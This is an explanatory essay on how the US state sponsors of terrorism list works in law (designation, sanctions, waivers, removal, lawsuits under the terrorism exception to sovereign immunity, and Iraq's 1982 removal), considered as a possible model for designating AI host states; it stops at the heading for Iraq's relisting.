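# The US state sponsors of terrorism list as a model for designating AI host states

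## How a country gets on the list, what follows and how it gets off

Since 1979 the United States has kept a list of state sponsors of terrorism, foreign governments that the Secretary of State has formally found to have repeatedly supported international terrorism. A listed government loses American aid and arms, faces licence requirements on sensitive American technology, and can be sued in American courts in cases where other governments are immune. A similar list could conceivably help govern artificial intelligence. A small number of companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and they train and run those systems in large computing facilities. An AI host state is a state on whose territory an AI developer, or the computing facility it uses, operates. Whether a state could be listed for hosting dangerous AI work depends largely on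 how the existing list works in law.

The three governments on the list in October 2026 are Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Watkins (2026), in *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*, named the same three on 24 August, the day the United States removed Syria. Syria had been on the list since December 1979, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from state sponsors of terrorism list*.

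### One finding, three statutes

Three statutes let the Secretary of State designate a country as a state sponsor of terrorism, and each carries its own penalty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2021). Section 620A of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 cuts off aid, section 40 of the Arms Export Control Act cuts off weapons, and section 1754(c) of the Export Controls Act of 2018 requires licences for dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods and technology with military uses. Section 1754(c) replaced section 6(j) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, the provision from which the list grew. Congress repealed nearly all of the 1979 act in 2018 but kept the existing listings in force. Under a transition clause in the U.S. Code, references in older laws to a country listed under section 6(j) now mean one listed under section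 1754(c).

The Secretary designates a government, putting it on the list, by formally determining that it has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism". All three statutes use this wording, which leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion. The government itself must provide the support, and must do so repeatedly, but Congress never fixed a number of times. None of the three sections, including section 620A as it stands in the U.S. Code, sets a standard of proof or gives the accused government a hearing. The statutes never require the Secretary to open an inquiry or make a finding, but the penalties follow if the Secretary makes the finding. The only formality is publication in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.

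Under section 1754(c), as codified in the U.S. Code, a determination made under section 620A, section 40 or any other law also counts as the determination for dual-use exports. Neither the aid statute nor the arms statute has a matching clause, so as the statutes are worded, a Secretary who wants the whole set of penalties has to invoke all three.

The Congressional Research Service notes that none of the three laws defines international terrorism. The closest definition is in another section of the U.S. Code, *Annual country reports on terrorism*, which requires the State Department to report on terrorism every year. It defines terrorism as premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by subnational groups or clandestine agents, and treats it as international when it involves the citizens or territory of more than one country. Congress wrote this definition for the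 annual report, so it guides listing decisions but does not bind them. Congress also specified in 1989 that a government's use of armed force in lawful self-defence is not in itself an act of international terrorism.

Section 40, which now appears in the U.S. Code as *Transactions with countries supporting acts of international terrorism*, goes further than the other two in one respect that bears on AI. Since 1994 the "acts of international terrorism" that count under it have included wilfully helping individuals or groups to get nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear material, and in 2002 Congress added help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A government can therefore meet the trigger by spreading a dangerous technology, even if no bombing or hijacking has taken place. This is a precedent for writing a technology into the trigger, but a narrow one, because the recipient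 must be an individual or a group and the help must be wilful.

### Sanctuary

Hosting concerns what a government lets other people do on its territory. Terrorism law addresses this through the concept of sanctuary, which is territory a government knowingly allows terrorists to use for training, financing, recruitment or transit. The concept predates the list: when Congress first enacted section 620A in 1976, it ended aid to countries that granted sanctuary to international terrorists. Sanctuary stayed in the section until 1989, when Congress substituted the present trigger.

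In 2004 Congress made sanctuary a ground for listing again, this time through section 6(j). The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 had reported on al-Qaeda's use of Afghanistan. Congress found, as the commission had, that complex terrorist operations need a place where governments and police will not interfere with them. It therefore widened the phrase "repeatedly provided support" to include the recurring use of any part of a country's territory as a sanctuary.

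A country's territory counts as a sanctuary if terrorists use it, whether to train, to raise or move money, to recruit, or to pass through, and the government either expressly consents to that use or knows of it and "allows, tolerates, or disregards" it. "Disregards" is the most demanding of these verbs for a host. A government that knows of a camp and ignores it is giving sanctuary, even if it has never given the group weapons or money, but a government that does not know of the camp is not. The annual report law accordingly directs the Secretary to assess how much each government knows about terrorist activity on its soil and what it has done to end it. It is less clear how to treat a government that knows but lacks the means to act. "Tolerates" suggests a choice, and Congress found in the same 2004 law that terrorists were seeking out failing states, whose governments may not have one.

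The sanctuary wording dropped out of the law of listing when section 6(j) was repealed in 2018, and section 1754(c) has nothing like it. A definition of sanctuary survives in the annual report law, but it covers only countries that are not on the list, and a finding of sanctuary carries no penalty. The Secretary could still treat harbouring as a form of support, because no statute defines support, but this would rest on an interpretation of a general word rather than on an express rule like the one in force between 2004 and 2018. Congress has thus let lapse the part of the listing law that is closest to hosting, and so the closest model for designating AI host states.

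### How a notice requirement became a list

The 1979 act required the administration to notify Congress before approving an export worth more than $7 million to a country if the Secretary of State had found that the country repeatedly supported terrorism and that the export would add significantly to its military potential or its ability to support terrorism. The act did not block any sales. Because being listed had few consequences, the act also had no procedure for removing a country, and the administration could drop Iraq in 1982 without certifying anything.

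Congress then tightened the provision every few years, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1980 it set a minimum notice period of 30 days. In 1985 it made each finding stand until the President justified a rescission, the formal removal of a designation. The President also had to certify that the government had not supported terrorism for six months and had given assurances that it would not do so in future. In 1986 Congress cut the threshold from $7 million to $1 million. The same act created section 40, which banned exports of listed weapons to any country under a section 6(j) finding. Congress made larger changes in 1989, when it removed the money threshold, so every export the act controlled needed a validated licence if it was going to a designated state. It also required the Secretary to publish each designation and added a second way off the list for governments whose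 leadership had changed. The same law rewrote sections 620A and 40 to use the common trigger.

The early versions contained no list. The list was the set of countries about which a Secretary had made a finding, which other laws then began to use. A designation list for AI could grow the same way, from a duty to tell a legislature about certain exports, and would be easier to pass in that form. The history is also a warning, because each later law that attached a new penalty to the section 6(j) finding raised the stakes of a determination that Congress had first designed for a reporting duty, and Congress never went back to define the finding's central term.

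### What follows from a designation

The oldest penalty is the loss of aid. Section 620A bars the United States from giving a listed country assistance under the Foreign Assistance Act, the Food for Peace Act or the Peace Corps Act, or support from the Export-Import Bank, the federal agency that finances purchases of American exports. A poor government may lose aid it depends on, but a rich one that takes no American aid loses almost nothing. This matters for AI because large computing facilities are expensive and tend to be in wealthy countries.

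Section 40 is stricter. When the Secretary makes the finding, the government must stop munitions deliveries already under way, end leases and loans of weapons, suspend export licences and withdraw any consent for other countries to pass on American arms. Private Americans may not sell or supply munitions to the listed country, or sell to an intermediary if they have reason to know the goods are going there. They are also liable for violations by foreign companies that they control in fact. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and the civil penalty can reach $500,000 for each violation. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on assistance to countries that provide military equipment to terrorist states* also requires the President to withhold American aid from any country that provides lethal military equipment to a listed one.

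Exporting dual-use goods to a listed country requires a licence if the Secretary also determines that the goods "could" make a significant contribution to the country's military potential or enhance its ability to support terrorism. The 1979 wording was "would". The change lowers the bar considerably, because almost any advanced good could make such a contribution. Before the Commerce Department issues a licence, it and the State Department must give three congressional committees 30 days' notice. The notice must describe the goods and their intended use, give the buyer's reasons for wanting them, and analyse how the sale would affect the country's military strength and the regional balance. Under the old section 6(j), the licence requirement carried an implied presumption of denial. Of all the penalties, the licence requirement would affect an AI host state most directly, because advanced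 AI chips are dual-use goods.

Once a country is listed, the United States must also oppose its membership in international financial institutions such as the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and oppose their lending to it. Other members can still approve a loan, but few governments in financial trouble would want to rely on that.

Separately, a 1996 criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2332d, forbids citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone else in the United States to engage in financial transactions with the government of a listed country. It applies to anyone who knew of the listing or had reasonable cause to know, and the maximum sentence is 10 years. The Treasury, in consultation with the State Department, can permit transactions by regulation, so the ban's actual reach depends on those regulations.

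Other statutes impose smaller penalties. Section 901(j) of the Internal Revenue Code denies American taxpayers a foreign tax credit for income taxes paid to a listed government, so a company can owe tax twice on income it earns there. Under the U.S. Code's *State sponsors of international terrorism*, exporters may send food, medicine and medical devices to listed governments only on special conditions. Since 1985, the U.S. Code's *Ban on importing goods and services from countries supporting terrorism* has also allowed the President to stop imports. Listing also removes part of a state's sovereign immunity, which normally protects it from lawsuits in other countries' courts.

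None of the three listing statutes forbids an American company to build a factory or a hotel in a listed country, yet American and Syrian officials described Syria's removal chiefly as a matter of private investment. WAM's *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list* (2026), which relays Reuters, reported that Damascus saw the designation as the last major obstacle to investment there. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose statement appears in Khaleej Times' *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list* (2026), likewise spoke of eliminating the final major barriers. Both governments had reason to make the removal sound important, and other sanctions on Syria also had to be lifted. Their claim is still plausible, because a bank that has to check whether a payment involves the government, whether the equipment needs a licence, and whether a court might later seize the funds has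 good reason to stay away altogether. If so, part of the list's effect comes from the caution of private firms rather than from anything Congress legislated.

### What is automatic and what a President can waive

Most of these penalties take effect automatically once the Secretary signs the finding. Relief is available case by case, on terms that vary by statute.

| Penalty | When it starts | How the executive can make an exception |
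|---|---|---|
| Aid, food aid, Peace Corps, Export-Import Bank support | On designation | The President waives the ban on national security or humanitarian grounds, 15 days after consulting and reporting to Congress |
| Arms | On designation, including deliveries under way | The President waives it for one transaction that is "essential to the national security interests" of the United States, with 15 days' notice |
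| Dual-use goods | On designation, plus the finding about military or terrorist use | Commerce issues a licence after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Financial transactions with the government | On designation | Treasury permits them by regulation |
| Import ban | Only if the President orders it | No exception needed |

The aid waiver is the most permissive. The President reports the type and amount of aid and the period the waiver covers, so one decision can allow a whole programme. However, humanitarian reasons cannot justify a waiver for military and security assistance or Export-Import Bank support, and a waiver under section 620A cannot release anything that section 40 also prohibits. No waiver can lift the arms ban for a whole country. Each sale needs its own report giving the market value and actual price of the weapons, the expected date, and the name of every government and significant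 private party involved.

Some exceptions do not require a waiver. Section 40 does not apply to transactions that the executive reports to Congress under the rules for overseeing intelligence activities, so covert supply remains possible. The Secretary may let deliveries already under way continue in "unusual and compelling circumstances" after consulting Congress. Congress can also fund aid to a listed country by stating in an annual spending law that the money is available notwithstanding any other provision of law. According to the Congressional Research Service, this wording is often used.

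A President cannot soften the arms and aid bans without writing to Congress, and cannot easily do so in private. But the statutes don't require Congress to approve the change. Members have time to object during the notice periods, but an objection has no legal effect unless Congress passes a law.

### Two routes off the list

To rescind a designation, the President must report to Congress. All three statutes offer the same two routes, which differ in what the President has to certify and how long he has to wait.

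Under the leadership route, the President certifies in a report to Congress that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, that its government is not supporting acts of international terrorism, and that it has given assurances that it will not do so in future. Congress must receive the report before the rescission takes effect, but there is no minimum interval, so in principle both could happen on the same day.

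The six-month route is for governments that have stayed in power but changed their conduct. At least 45 days before the rescission takes effect, the President must submit a report justifying it and certifying that the government has not supported international terrorism during the preceding six months and has given the same assurances about the future. In past cases the Secretary has published a notice that a designation was under review, but the law does not require one. Nobody has to announce when the six months began, so the President can count a half-year that has already passed.

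Neither route off the list requires a government to admit what it did, compensate victims, hand over suspects or accept inspectors. The required assurances can be given in a letter. The President makes the certification, and the statutes provide for no outside body to check it. A government that has not supported terrorism for six months, or even twenty years, has no right to be removed, because the statutes limit when a President may remove a country but never oblige him to do so.

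Syria's removal appears to have followed the six-month route, because President Trump gave Congress 45 days' notice. He notified Congress on 8 July 2026, as WAM reported. The notice period ended on Saturday 22 August, and Syria came off the list on Monday 24 August. The leadership route also seems to have been available, since rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and it would have required no wait.

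The United States has removed a country from the list eight times, counting Syria. Iraq was removed twice. South Yemen did not need to reform to leave the list in 1990, because it merged with North Yemen and ceased to exist.

### How far Congress can block a removal

Section 40 has included a procedure for Congress to stop a rescission since 1991. The aid statute and the export control law of 2018 have no such procedure. It applies only to the six-month route. If the President instead certifies a change of leadership and policies, there is no waiting period in which Congress could act and no special resolution for it to pass.

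Where the procedure does apply, Congress has 45 days from receiving the President's report to block the rescission by enacting a joint resolution in wording prescribed by section 40. The resolution must pass both chambers and go to the President, who made the decision being challenged and can veto the resolution. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress cannot use an easier method, such as a vote of one chamber, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without sending the measure to the President.

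The procedure gives opponents some help. A committee that has not acted on the resolution within 15 calendar days of its introduction loses control of it. The motion to take it up cannot be debated, the resolution cannot be amended, and debate in each chamber is limited to ten hours, which rules out a Senate filibuster. A simple majority in each chamber can therefore send the resolution to the President. But if the committees use their 15 days and the President takes the ten days, excluding Sundays, that the Constitution gives him to sign or veto a bill, less than three weeks remain for floor votes in both chambers and any override.

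If Congress blocked a removal, the country could still end up partly off the list. The resolution's prescribed wording prohibits rescission only of the section 40 determination, so the arms ban would stay. The terrorism finding behind the dual-use licence rule would also stay, because of the carry-over clause. The aid ban has no such clause, so on the text a President could still rescind the section 620A finding and resume aid to a country that remained barred from buying weapons. No court has had to decide this, because Congress has never blocked a removal. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress did not try to use the procedure for Libya in 2006 or for Cuba in 2015. Members objected instead through resolutions that expressed an opinion and bills that never became law.

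Putting a government back on the list is far simpler than taking it off. The Secretary makes a new finding and publishes it, with no 45-day wait or certification. Secretaries have relisted Iraq, North Korea and Cuba, each of which an earlier administration had removed.

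## Lawsuits against listed states

A listed state loses its immunity, which lets private people sue it for money. The executive can waive the aid and export penalties, but a court judgment stays in force when administrations change. American courts have issued such judgments against listed states, especially Iran, which has never paid them.

### From immunity to the 1996 exception

Sovereign immunity treats states as legal equals, so one state's courts do not judge another. Every government benefits from the rule because it would rather not answer to foreign courts itself. For much of the twentieth century, American judges asked the State Department whether to grant immunity in a particular case and followed its answer. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 gave the decision to the courts. Under the act, a foreign state is immune unless an exception applies. The main original exceptions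 covered commercial dealings and injuries inside the United States.

Relatives of people killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, sued Libya, but a federal court dismissed their case in 1995 because Libya was immune and no exception to immunity covered the bombing. In April 1996 Congress added an exception for terrorism, but only for states that the Secretary of State had put on the list. The executive branch therefore decided which states could be sued under the exception, and victims could not use it against an ally that the Secretary preferred not to list.

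In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington held, in *Cicippio-Puleo v. Iran*, that the 1996 provision removed a foreign state's immunity without giving victims any federal claim against the state itself. Plaintiffs had to rely on the injury law of whichever American state applied to them, so relatives of people who died in the same attack could get different results. Congress replaced the provision in January 2008 with the present terrorism exception, 28 U.S.C. 1605A. The new law created a federal right to sue and allowed punitive damages, as the Justice Department (2019) explained in a brief to the Supreme Court.

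### What a plaintiff has to show

The U.S. Code's *Terrorism exception to the jurisdictional immunity of a foreign state* sets four conditions:

1. The plaintiff seeks money for a death or personal injury that resulted from torture, extrajudicial killing, aircraft sabotage or hostage taking, or from material support for one of these. A state official, employee or agent must have committed the act or given the support as part of the job.
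2. The victim or the claimant was, at the time, an American national, a member of the US armed forces, or someone working for the US government as an employee or under a contract.
3. The Secretary had designated the state when the act occurred, or designated it as a result of the act. The state must also still be on the list when the plaintiff files, or have been on it at some point in the preceding six months.
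4. If the act took place in the defendant state, the plaintiff has offered that state a reasonable chance to arbitrate.

Most cases depend on proving material support, because listed governments usually work through armed groups. The terrorism exception to sovereign immunity uses the criminal-law definition of material support, which includes money, weapons, training, lodging, safehouses and transport. A government that shelters a group can therefore be liable for what the group does, even though Congress let the listing law's sanctuary wording lapse in 2018. The exception covers only acts of deliberate violence and support for them, so it would exclude most harm from a dangerous AI system.

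Victims have six months after a state's removal from the list to sue it under this exception. Syria came off the list on 24 August 2026, so victims have until about 24 February 2027 to file over attacks that took place while it was listed. They must also meet a separate limit, generally ten years from the attack. Suits already filed can continue, because the statute's listing requirement applies as of the filing date.

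### One case against Iran, from complaint to collection

On 23 October 1983 a truck bomb destroyed the US Marine barracks in Beirut and killed 241 American service members. Survivors and relatives sued Iran in a federal court in Washington in 2001, in *Peterson v. Islamic Republic of Iran*. The Secretary of State did not list Iran until January 1984, so the plaintiffs had to rely on the clause covering states designated as a result of the act.

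Iran never appeared in the lawsuit over the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut. Even when a foreign state stays away, the plaintiffs must prove their claim with evidence that satisfies the judge, so Judge Royce Lamberth heard two days of testimony in 2003. A retired admiral described an intercepted message in which Iran told its ambassador in Damascus to arrange an attack on the Marines. Lamberth found Iran liable, and in 2007 he set damages at about $2.65 billion. He awarded relatives of the dead standard sums, including $8 million for a spouse, $5 million for a parent and $2.5 million for a brother or sister. Later awards brought the plaintiffs' judgments to more than $8 billion in compensatory and punitive damages, according to *Peterson v. Bank Markazi* (2024), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

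Victims found it harder to collect a judgment than to win one. The Second Circuit treats a state's immunity from suit and its property's immunity from seizure as separate protections, so a state can lose one and keep the other. Section 1610 of the same chapter sets out which property a creditor can take, and at first terrorism victims could take only property in the United States that the state used for commercial activity. Section 1611 protects a central bank's own funds. Iran had very little commercial property in the United States, so in 2002 Congress let victims collect from blocked assets, meaning foreign property that the President has frozen.

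In 2008, Congress made it easier to collect judgments against listed states from the property of their state-owned companies, but the Supreme Court read that change narrowly in *Rubin v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018). Victims of a 1997 bombing in Jerusalem had tried to seize ancient Persian tablets that Iran had lent to the University of Chicago. The Court held that the 2008 change did not by itself lift the tablets' immunity from seizure.

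The Beirut plaintiffs found more valuable assets, about $1.75 billion in bonds in a Citibank account in New York. Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, had an interest in them. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the bank held them through Clearstream, a Luxembourg company that keeps securities for financial institutions, and in 2008 it also put an Italian bank between itself and the bonds. President Obama froze Iranian bank property in February 2012. Later that year Congress passed a law that identified the lawsuit by its docket number and made the assets in it available to the victims. The court hearing the suit only had to make certain findings, chiefly that Iran owned the assets.

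Bank Markazi argued that Congress had in effect decided the case. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. Justice Ginsburg wrote that Congress may change the law that governs a pending case even when the change settles the outcome, and that the political branches have long controlled foreign state property. Chief Justice Roberts dissented because he thought Congress had simply picked the winner. Winning took the plaintiffs 15 years from their complaint and required a special act of Congress.

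The plaintiffs have not yet succeeded in a second attempt to collect Bank Markazi's assets. Clearstream also held a $1.68 billion right to payment for the bank in Luxembourg, and Congress amended the 2012 law in 2019 to cover it. A district judge ordered the money turned over, but the Second Circuit vacated that order in November 2024. It held that the district court had jurisdiction over Clearstream but not over Bank Markazi, and sent the case back to decide who owned the assets under state law.

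Other victims have had to look for whatever Iranian property they can find. In March 2026 prosecutors settled a case over 650 Fifth Avenue, a Manhattan tower in which an Iranian state bank had a hidden interest. Victims were to receive about $318 million in total, according to the IRS's *SDNY announces recovery of hundreds of millions of dollars for victims* (2026). JNS's *Multi-million-dollar settlement awarded to victims of Iran-sponsored terrorism* reported that they received $129 million that month and would get the remaining $189 million over three years. A New York court has also let families of 9/11 victims pursue $344 million in frozen cryptocurrency that US officials linked to Iran, as Patti's *9/11 Families Cleared To Pursue Iran-Linked Crypto Assets* reported in July 2026. These sums are small compared with the judgments. A rich country with large investments in New York would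 be much more exposed, which matters for any list that might include wealthy AI host states.

### Awards against payments

Because so few victims could collect, Congress created the United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Justice for United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Act* (2025) describes its rules. Claimants generally need a final judgment from a federal district court against a designated state. The fund covers only compensatory damages, up to $20 million for an individual and $35 million for a family. Americans held in the Tehran embassy between 1979 and 1981 can claim $10,000 for each day of captivity without winning a lawsuit. In each round of payments, every claimant in a group receives the same percentage of what they are owed.

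In January, the Justice Department (2026) announced the sixth and largest round of payments, $2.825 billion for nearly 22,000 people. *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks* (Graue, Mears and Milner 2026) compares the total paid so far with the claims.

| Claimants | Eligible claims | Share the fund has awarded | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11-related | $86.3 billion | 7.4% | $6.4 billion |
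| All others | $26.9 billion | 15.1% | $4.1 billion |
| Together | $113.2 billion | 9.2% | $10.4 billion |

The last column and the combined row are calculated from Graue and colleagues' figures, and the sums agree with the total they give. The two groups differ because the law has split each round equally between them since 2019, although the 9/11 group's claims are more than three times as large. Graue and colleagues did the study without pay for three 9/11 widows who want the split changed, but they used government data and their totals fit the official ones. The Congressional Research Service, for example, put the amount still unpaid after the fifth round at about $102 billion.

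The eligible claims also understate what the states owe, since they leave out punitive damages and anything above the caps.

Listed states have contributed very little to the fund. Graue and colleagues attribute $6.68 billion of its payments to money that Congress appropriated. That figure seems to include the first deposit, $1.025 billion from a settlement with the French bank BNP Paribas over sanctions violations. The rest came mostly from fines and forfeitures in American enforcement cases. American taxpayers and companies that broke sanctions have therefore paid most of the compensation, so the fund does little to punish the states that lost in court.

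Much of this debt has never been tested in a contested trial. In May 2026 a New York judge entered more default judgments against Iran over the 9/11 attacks, on the ground that it had given al-Qaeda material support. JNS's *US State Department transmits ruling finding Iran liable for 9/11 attacks* reported that Iran had taken no part in the case and paid nothing. The 9/11 Commission had reported that al-Qaeda members travelled through Iran, but it found no evidence that Iran knew of the plot. A finding of material support does not require such knowledge, and a judge must weigh the evidence even when only one side appears. Even so, the largest group of claims against Iran rests on a link to the attacks that a defence lawyer would have challenged.

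The total is still growing. In September 2026, a US court held Iran and North Korea responsible for supporting the groups that attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Суд США признал Иран и КНДР ответственными за поддержку террористов* (2026).

### What a President can take away from plaintiffs

*Republic of Iraq v. Beaty* (2009) shows that Congress and the President can end suits that are already under way. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Congress let the President make any law "that applies to countries that have supported terrorism" inapplicable to Iraq. President George W. Bush used the power in May. Americans who had sued over their treatment by Saddam Hussein's government argued that Congress had meant laws on sanctions and aid, not those on the jurisdiction of courts. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the power also covered the terrorism exception,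 so Iraq regained its immunity even in pending cases.

Congress had tried to prevent that result by declaring in the 2008 law, in a clause preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, that the 2003 act had never authorised anyone to remove a court's jurisdiction. But the 2008 law let the President waive its provisions for Iraq, and Bush did so on the day he signed it. *Beaty* therefore depended on an unusual wartime statute. An ordinary rescission does not affect existing suits, and a President who wants to end them needs a new law or a settlement with the foreign government.

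The plaintiffs won *Opati v. Republic of Sudan* (2020), whose facts are closer to hosting than those of the Beirut case. The trial court found that Sudan had given al-Qaeda a safe haven from which to prepare the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, and awarded roughly $10.2 billion, about $4.3 billion of it punitive. An appeals court struck out the punitive damages, reasoning that Congress had not clearly allowed them for attacks before 2008. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that Congress had plainly extended the new right to sue, including for punitive damages, to victims of earlier attacks. Designation can thus expose a state to penalties that did not exist when it acted, although Sudan settled for a small fraction of the award as part of its removal from the list.

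### Objections in international law

Foreign governments object that no state may remove another's immunity on its own authority. The Iran Primer's *Supreme Court Orders Iran to Compensate Terror Victims* (2016) reports that the 120-member Non-Aligned Movement protested to the UN Secretary-General after the *Bank Markazi* ruling. Iran has also copied the method. PressTV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026) quotes an Iranian judicial official who claims that Iran's courts have awarded more than $290 billion against the United States. PressTV is Iranian state media, and the official gave no details of the judgments he said Iran had already enforced. Even so, the judgments illustrate why governments value immunity as a mutual arrangement.

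The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, gave the objection strong support in *Germany v. Italy* (2012). Italian courts had let victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany. The Court held by twelve votes to three that this broke international law, because immunity determines which court may hear a claim and does not depend on how grave the alleged crime was. Otherwise a plaintiff could defeat immunity by pleading a serious enough wrong. The Court also observed that no other country's legislation had a counterpart to the American terrorism exception. This weakens the case for the exception, since customary international law depends on what states generally do. However, the dispute concerned the conduct of armed forces in wartime, so the ruling does not directly settle whether a state can be sued for sponsoring terrorism. In 2014 Italy's Constitutional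 Court refused to give the judgment full effect.

Iran then sued the United States itself, in *Certain Iranian Assets*, under a 1955 friendship treaty between the two countries. Relying on the treaty limited what Iran could win. In 2019 the Court decided that the treaty did not protect sovereign immunity, and it never ruled on whether the terrorism exception is lawful. In March 2023 it held that it had no jurisdiction over the claims about Bank Markazi, because a central bank managing its reserves is not a "company" under the treaty. But it found that the United States had violated the treaty in its treatment of other Iranian companies, and it gave the parties 24 months to agree on compensation before either could ask the Court to set the amount.

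### Canada's list

Canada enacted a similar exception in March 2012, weeks after the Court had noted that only the United States had one. The Canadian cabinet can list a foreign state if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it supports or has supported terrorism, whereas the American designation requires repeated support. A listed state loses its immunity in suits over support for terrorism since 1 January 1985. Canada listed Iran and Syria in September 2012 and removed Syria in December 2025. Its courts have also enforced American terrorism judgments against Iranian property in Canada, which gives plaintiffs another place to try to collect.

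Iran's case against Canada raises the question that the Court avoided in the American case. Iran argues that Canada's law and the judgments under it violate its immunity under customary international law. It accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about state immunity on 26 June 2023 and sued the next day. It could do so because Canada had also accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its own acceptance in the 1980s. The Court had not ruled by the end of 2025. If Iran wins, Canada would have to change its law or defy the judgment, and other governments would have good reason not to allow lawsuits against states they list.

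### Suing states that are not on the list

In 2016 Congress passed the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA), which opened a way to sue foreign states that the Secretary of State has not listed. Families of 9/11 victims wanted to sue Saudi Arabia, which has never been on the list. President Obama vetoed the bill, warning that other countries would respond with suits against American officials and soldiers, but Congress overrode the veto.

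JASTA's exception, codified as *Responsibility of foreign states for international terrorism against the United States*, lets a court hear claims against any foreign state, but on narrower facts. The injury or death must occur in the United States and be caused by both an act of international terrorism there and wrongful conduct, in the United States or abroad, by the state or its officials. Negligence is not enough, and acts of war do not count. The executive can ask the court to pause a case while it negotiates with the foreign government.

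| | Terrorism exception (1605A) | JASTA (1605B) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | States on the list, with a six-month tail after removal | Any foreign state |
| Where the harm occurs | Anywhere | In the United States |
| Required conduct | One of four violent acts, or material support for one | A wrongful act beyond negligence that helped cause terrorism |
| Who controls access | The Secretary of State, through the list | The court, which the executive can ask for a pause |

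Saudi Arabia has fought the 9/11 case for years, and in August 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss it. A listed state with little left to lose in the United States can ignore a suit, but a wealthy trading partner cannot easily do so, and its defence makes the evidence more reliable. JASTA also shows that Congress can expose a state to lawsuits without listing it, at least for conduct that harms people inside the United States.

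### Victims and the price of removal

Section 1605A ties the right to sue to the list, so victims have a direct interest in keeping a state on it. Removing a state cuts off new claims after six months and can reduce the income of the compensation fund, which depends on penalties for illegal dealings with state sponsors. Victims can also press Congress, which has rewritten the collection rules for them several times.

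In July 2026, a coalition of victims demanded that Iran pay restitution before the United States returned or unfroze any Iranian money under a peace deal (Kaplan 2026, *Victims of Iranian-sponsored terror asking Trump to demand restitution*). Frozen assets are the President's main bargaining chip in such talks, and any money that victims collect from them reduces what he can offer.

In practice, unpaid judgments can make compensation a condition for removal from the list, because a government that wants normal trade needs to move money through New York without creditors seizing it. Libya and Sudan both paid to settle claims as they restored normal relations. When the fund pays a victim, the United States takes over that part of the claim, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the President must pursue it, for example in talks on normalising relations. A President can also settle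 Americans' claims against a foreign state, a power the Supreme Court upheld in 1981 when it approved the agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis. But the 9/11 claims alone come to $86.3 billion, and Iran is unlikely to pay anything near that. A President who wanted to take Iran off the list would therefore have to persuade thousands of American families to accept a small part of what the courts awarded, or settle their claims over their objections.

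## Iraq and Syria: removal when alliances or governments changed

The first four governments on the list were Iraq, Syria, Libya and South Yemen. The United States removed Iraq in 1982 because it did not want Iraq to lose its war with Iran. Presidents removed Iraq again in 2004 and Syria in 2026, after new governments had replaced the ones that the Secretary of State had listed.

### Iraq in 1982

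Iraq was on the list for sheltering and supporting Palestinian armed groups. The best known was the Abu Nidal Organization, which had its headquarters in Baghdad and murdered Israelis, Jews and moderate Palestinian officials in several countries. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, but by early 1982 Iran was winning back territory. The Reagan administration feared that an Iranian victory would threaten the Gulf's oil states, and it took Iraq off the list in February 1982.

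The law had no removal procedure yet, and the administration apparently did not consult Congress about removing Iraq. The removal had little direct legal effect because a listing still had few consequences, but its political effect was larger. By the end of the year, the US government was guaranteeing loans for Iraqi purchases of American farm goods.

The State Department said that Iraq's record had improved and that removing it from the list would encourage further improvement. This claim had some basis, since Iraq had been mending relations with the conservative Arab monarchies. But Palestinian armed groups were still based in Baghdad. In June 1982, Abu Nidal's gunmen shot and badly wounded the Israeli ambassador in London. In August, a bomb planted by the 15 May Organization, another of these groups, exploded on a Pan Am flight to Honolulu and killed a Japanese teenager. The administration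 did not put Iraq back on the list after either attack.

Officials were franker later. Noel Koch, who ran the Defense Department's counterterrorism programme at the time, said that nobody had doubted Iraq's continuing involvement in terrorism and that the real reason for the removal was to help Iraq in its war with Iran. Howard Teicher, a former National Security Council staff member, swore in a 1995 affidavit that President Reagan decided in June 1982 to do whatever was necessary and legal to keep Iraq from losing. Both men were recalling events from years before, but a declassified letter from the period supports Koch. In December 1983 Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, urged the Export-Import Bank to lend to Iraq, writing that Saddam Hussein had recently ended all assistance to the principal terrorist group of concern. Iraq had therefore still been helping that group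 long after its removal from the list.

Eagleburger's letter also gives some support to the official explanation. American diplomats had pressed Iraq about Abu Nidal, and Iraq expelled him in November 1983. Removing Iraq from the list may have made the expulsion easier to obtain, although Iraq also badly needed American credit. The group moved its headquarters to Syria, which was already on the list and so had less to lose by taking it in. A company that one government expels for dangerous AI work could move to a state that has already been cut off from American trade.

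The six-month certification that Congress introduced in 1985 closed the gap that the administration had used to remove Iraq from the list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the certification originally ruled out any support, "including support or sanctuary for any major terrorist or terrorist group in its territory". No President could truthfully have signed it in 1982, because Abu Nidal was in Baghdad.

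### Relisted in 1990, removed in 2004

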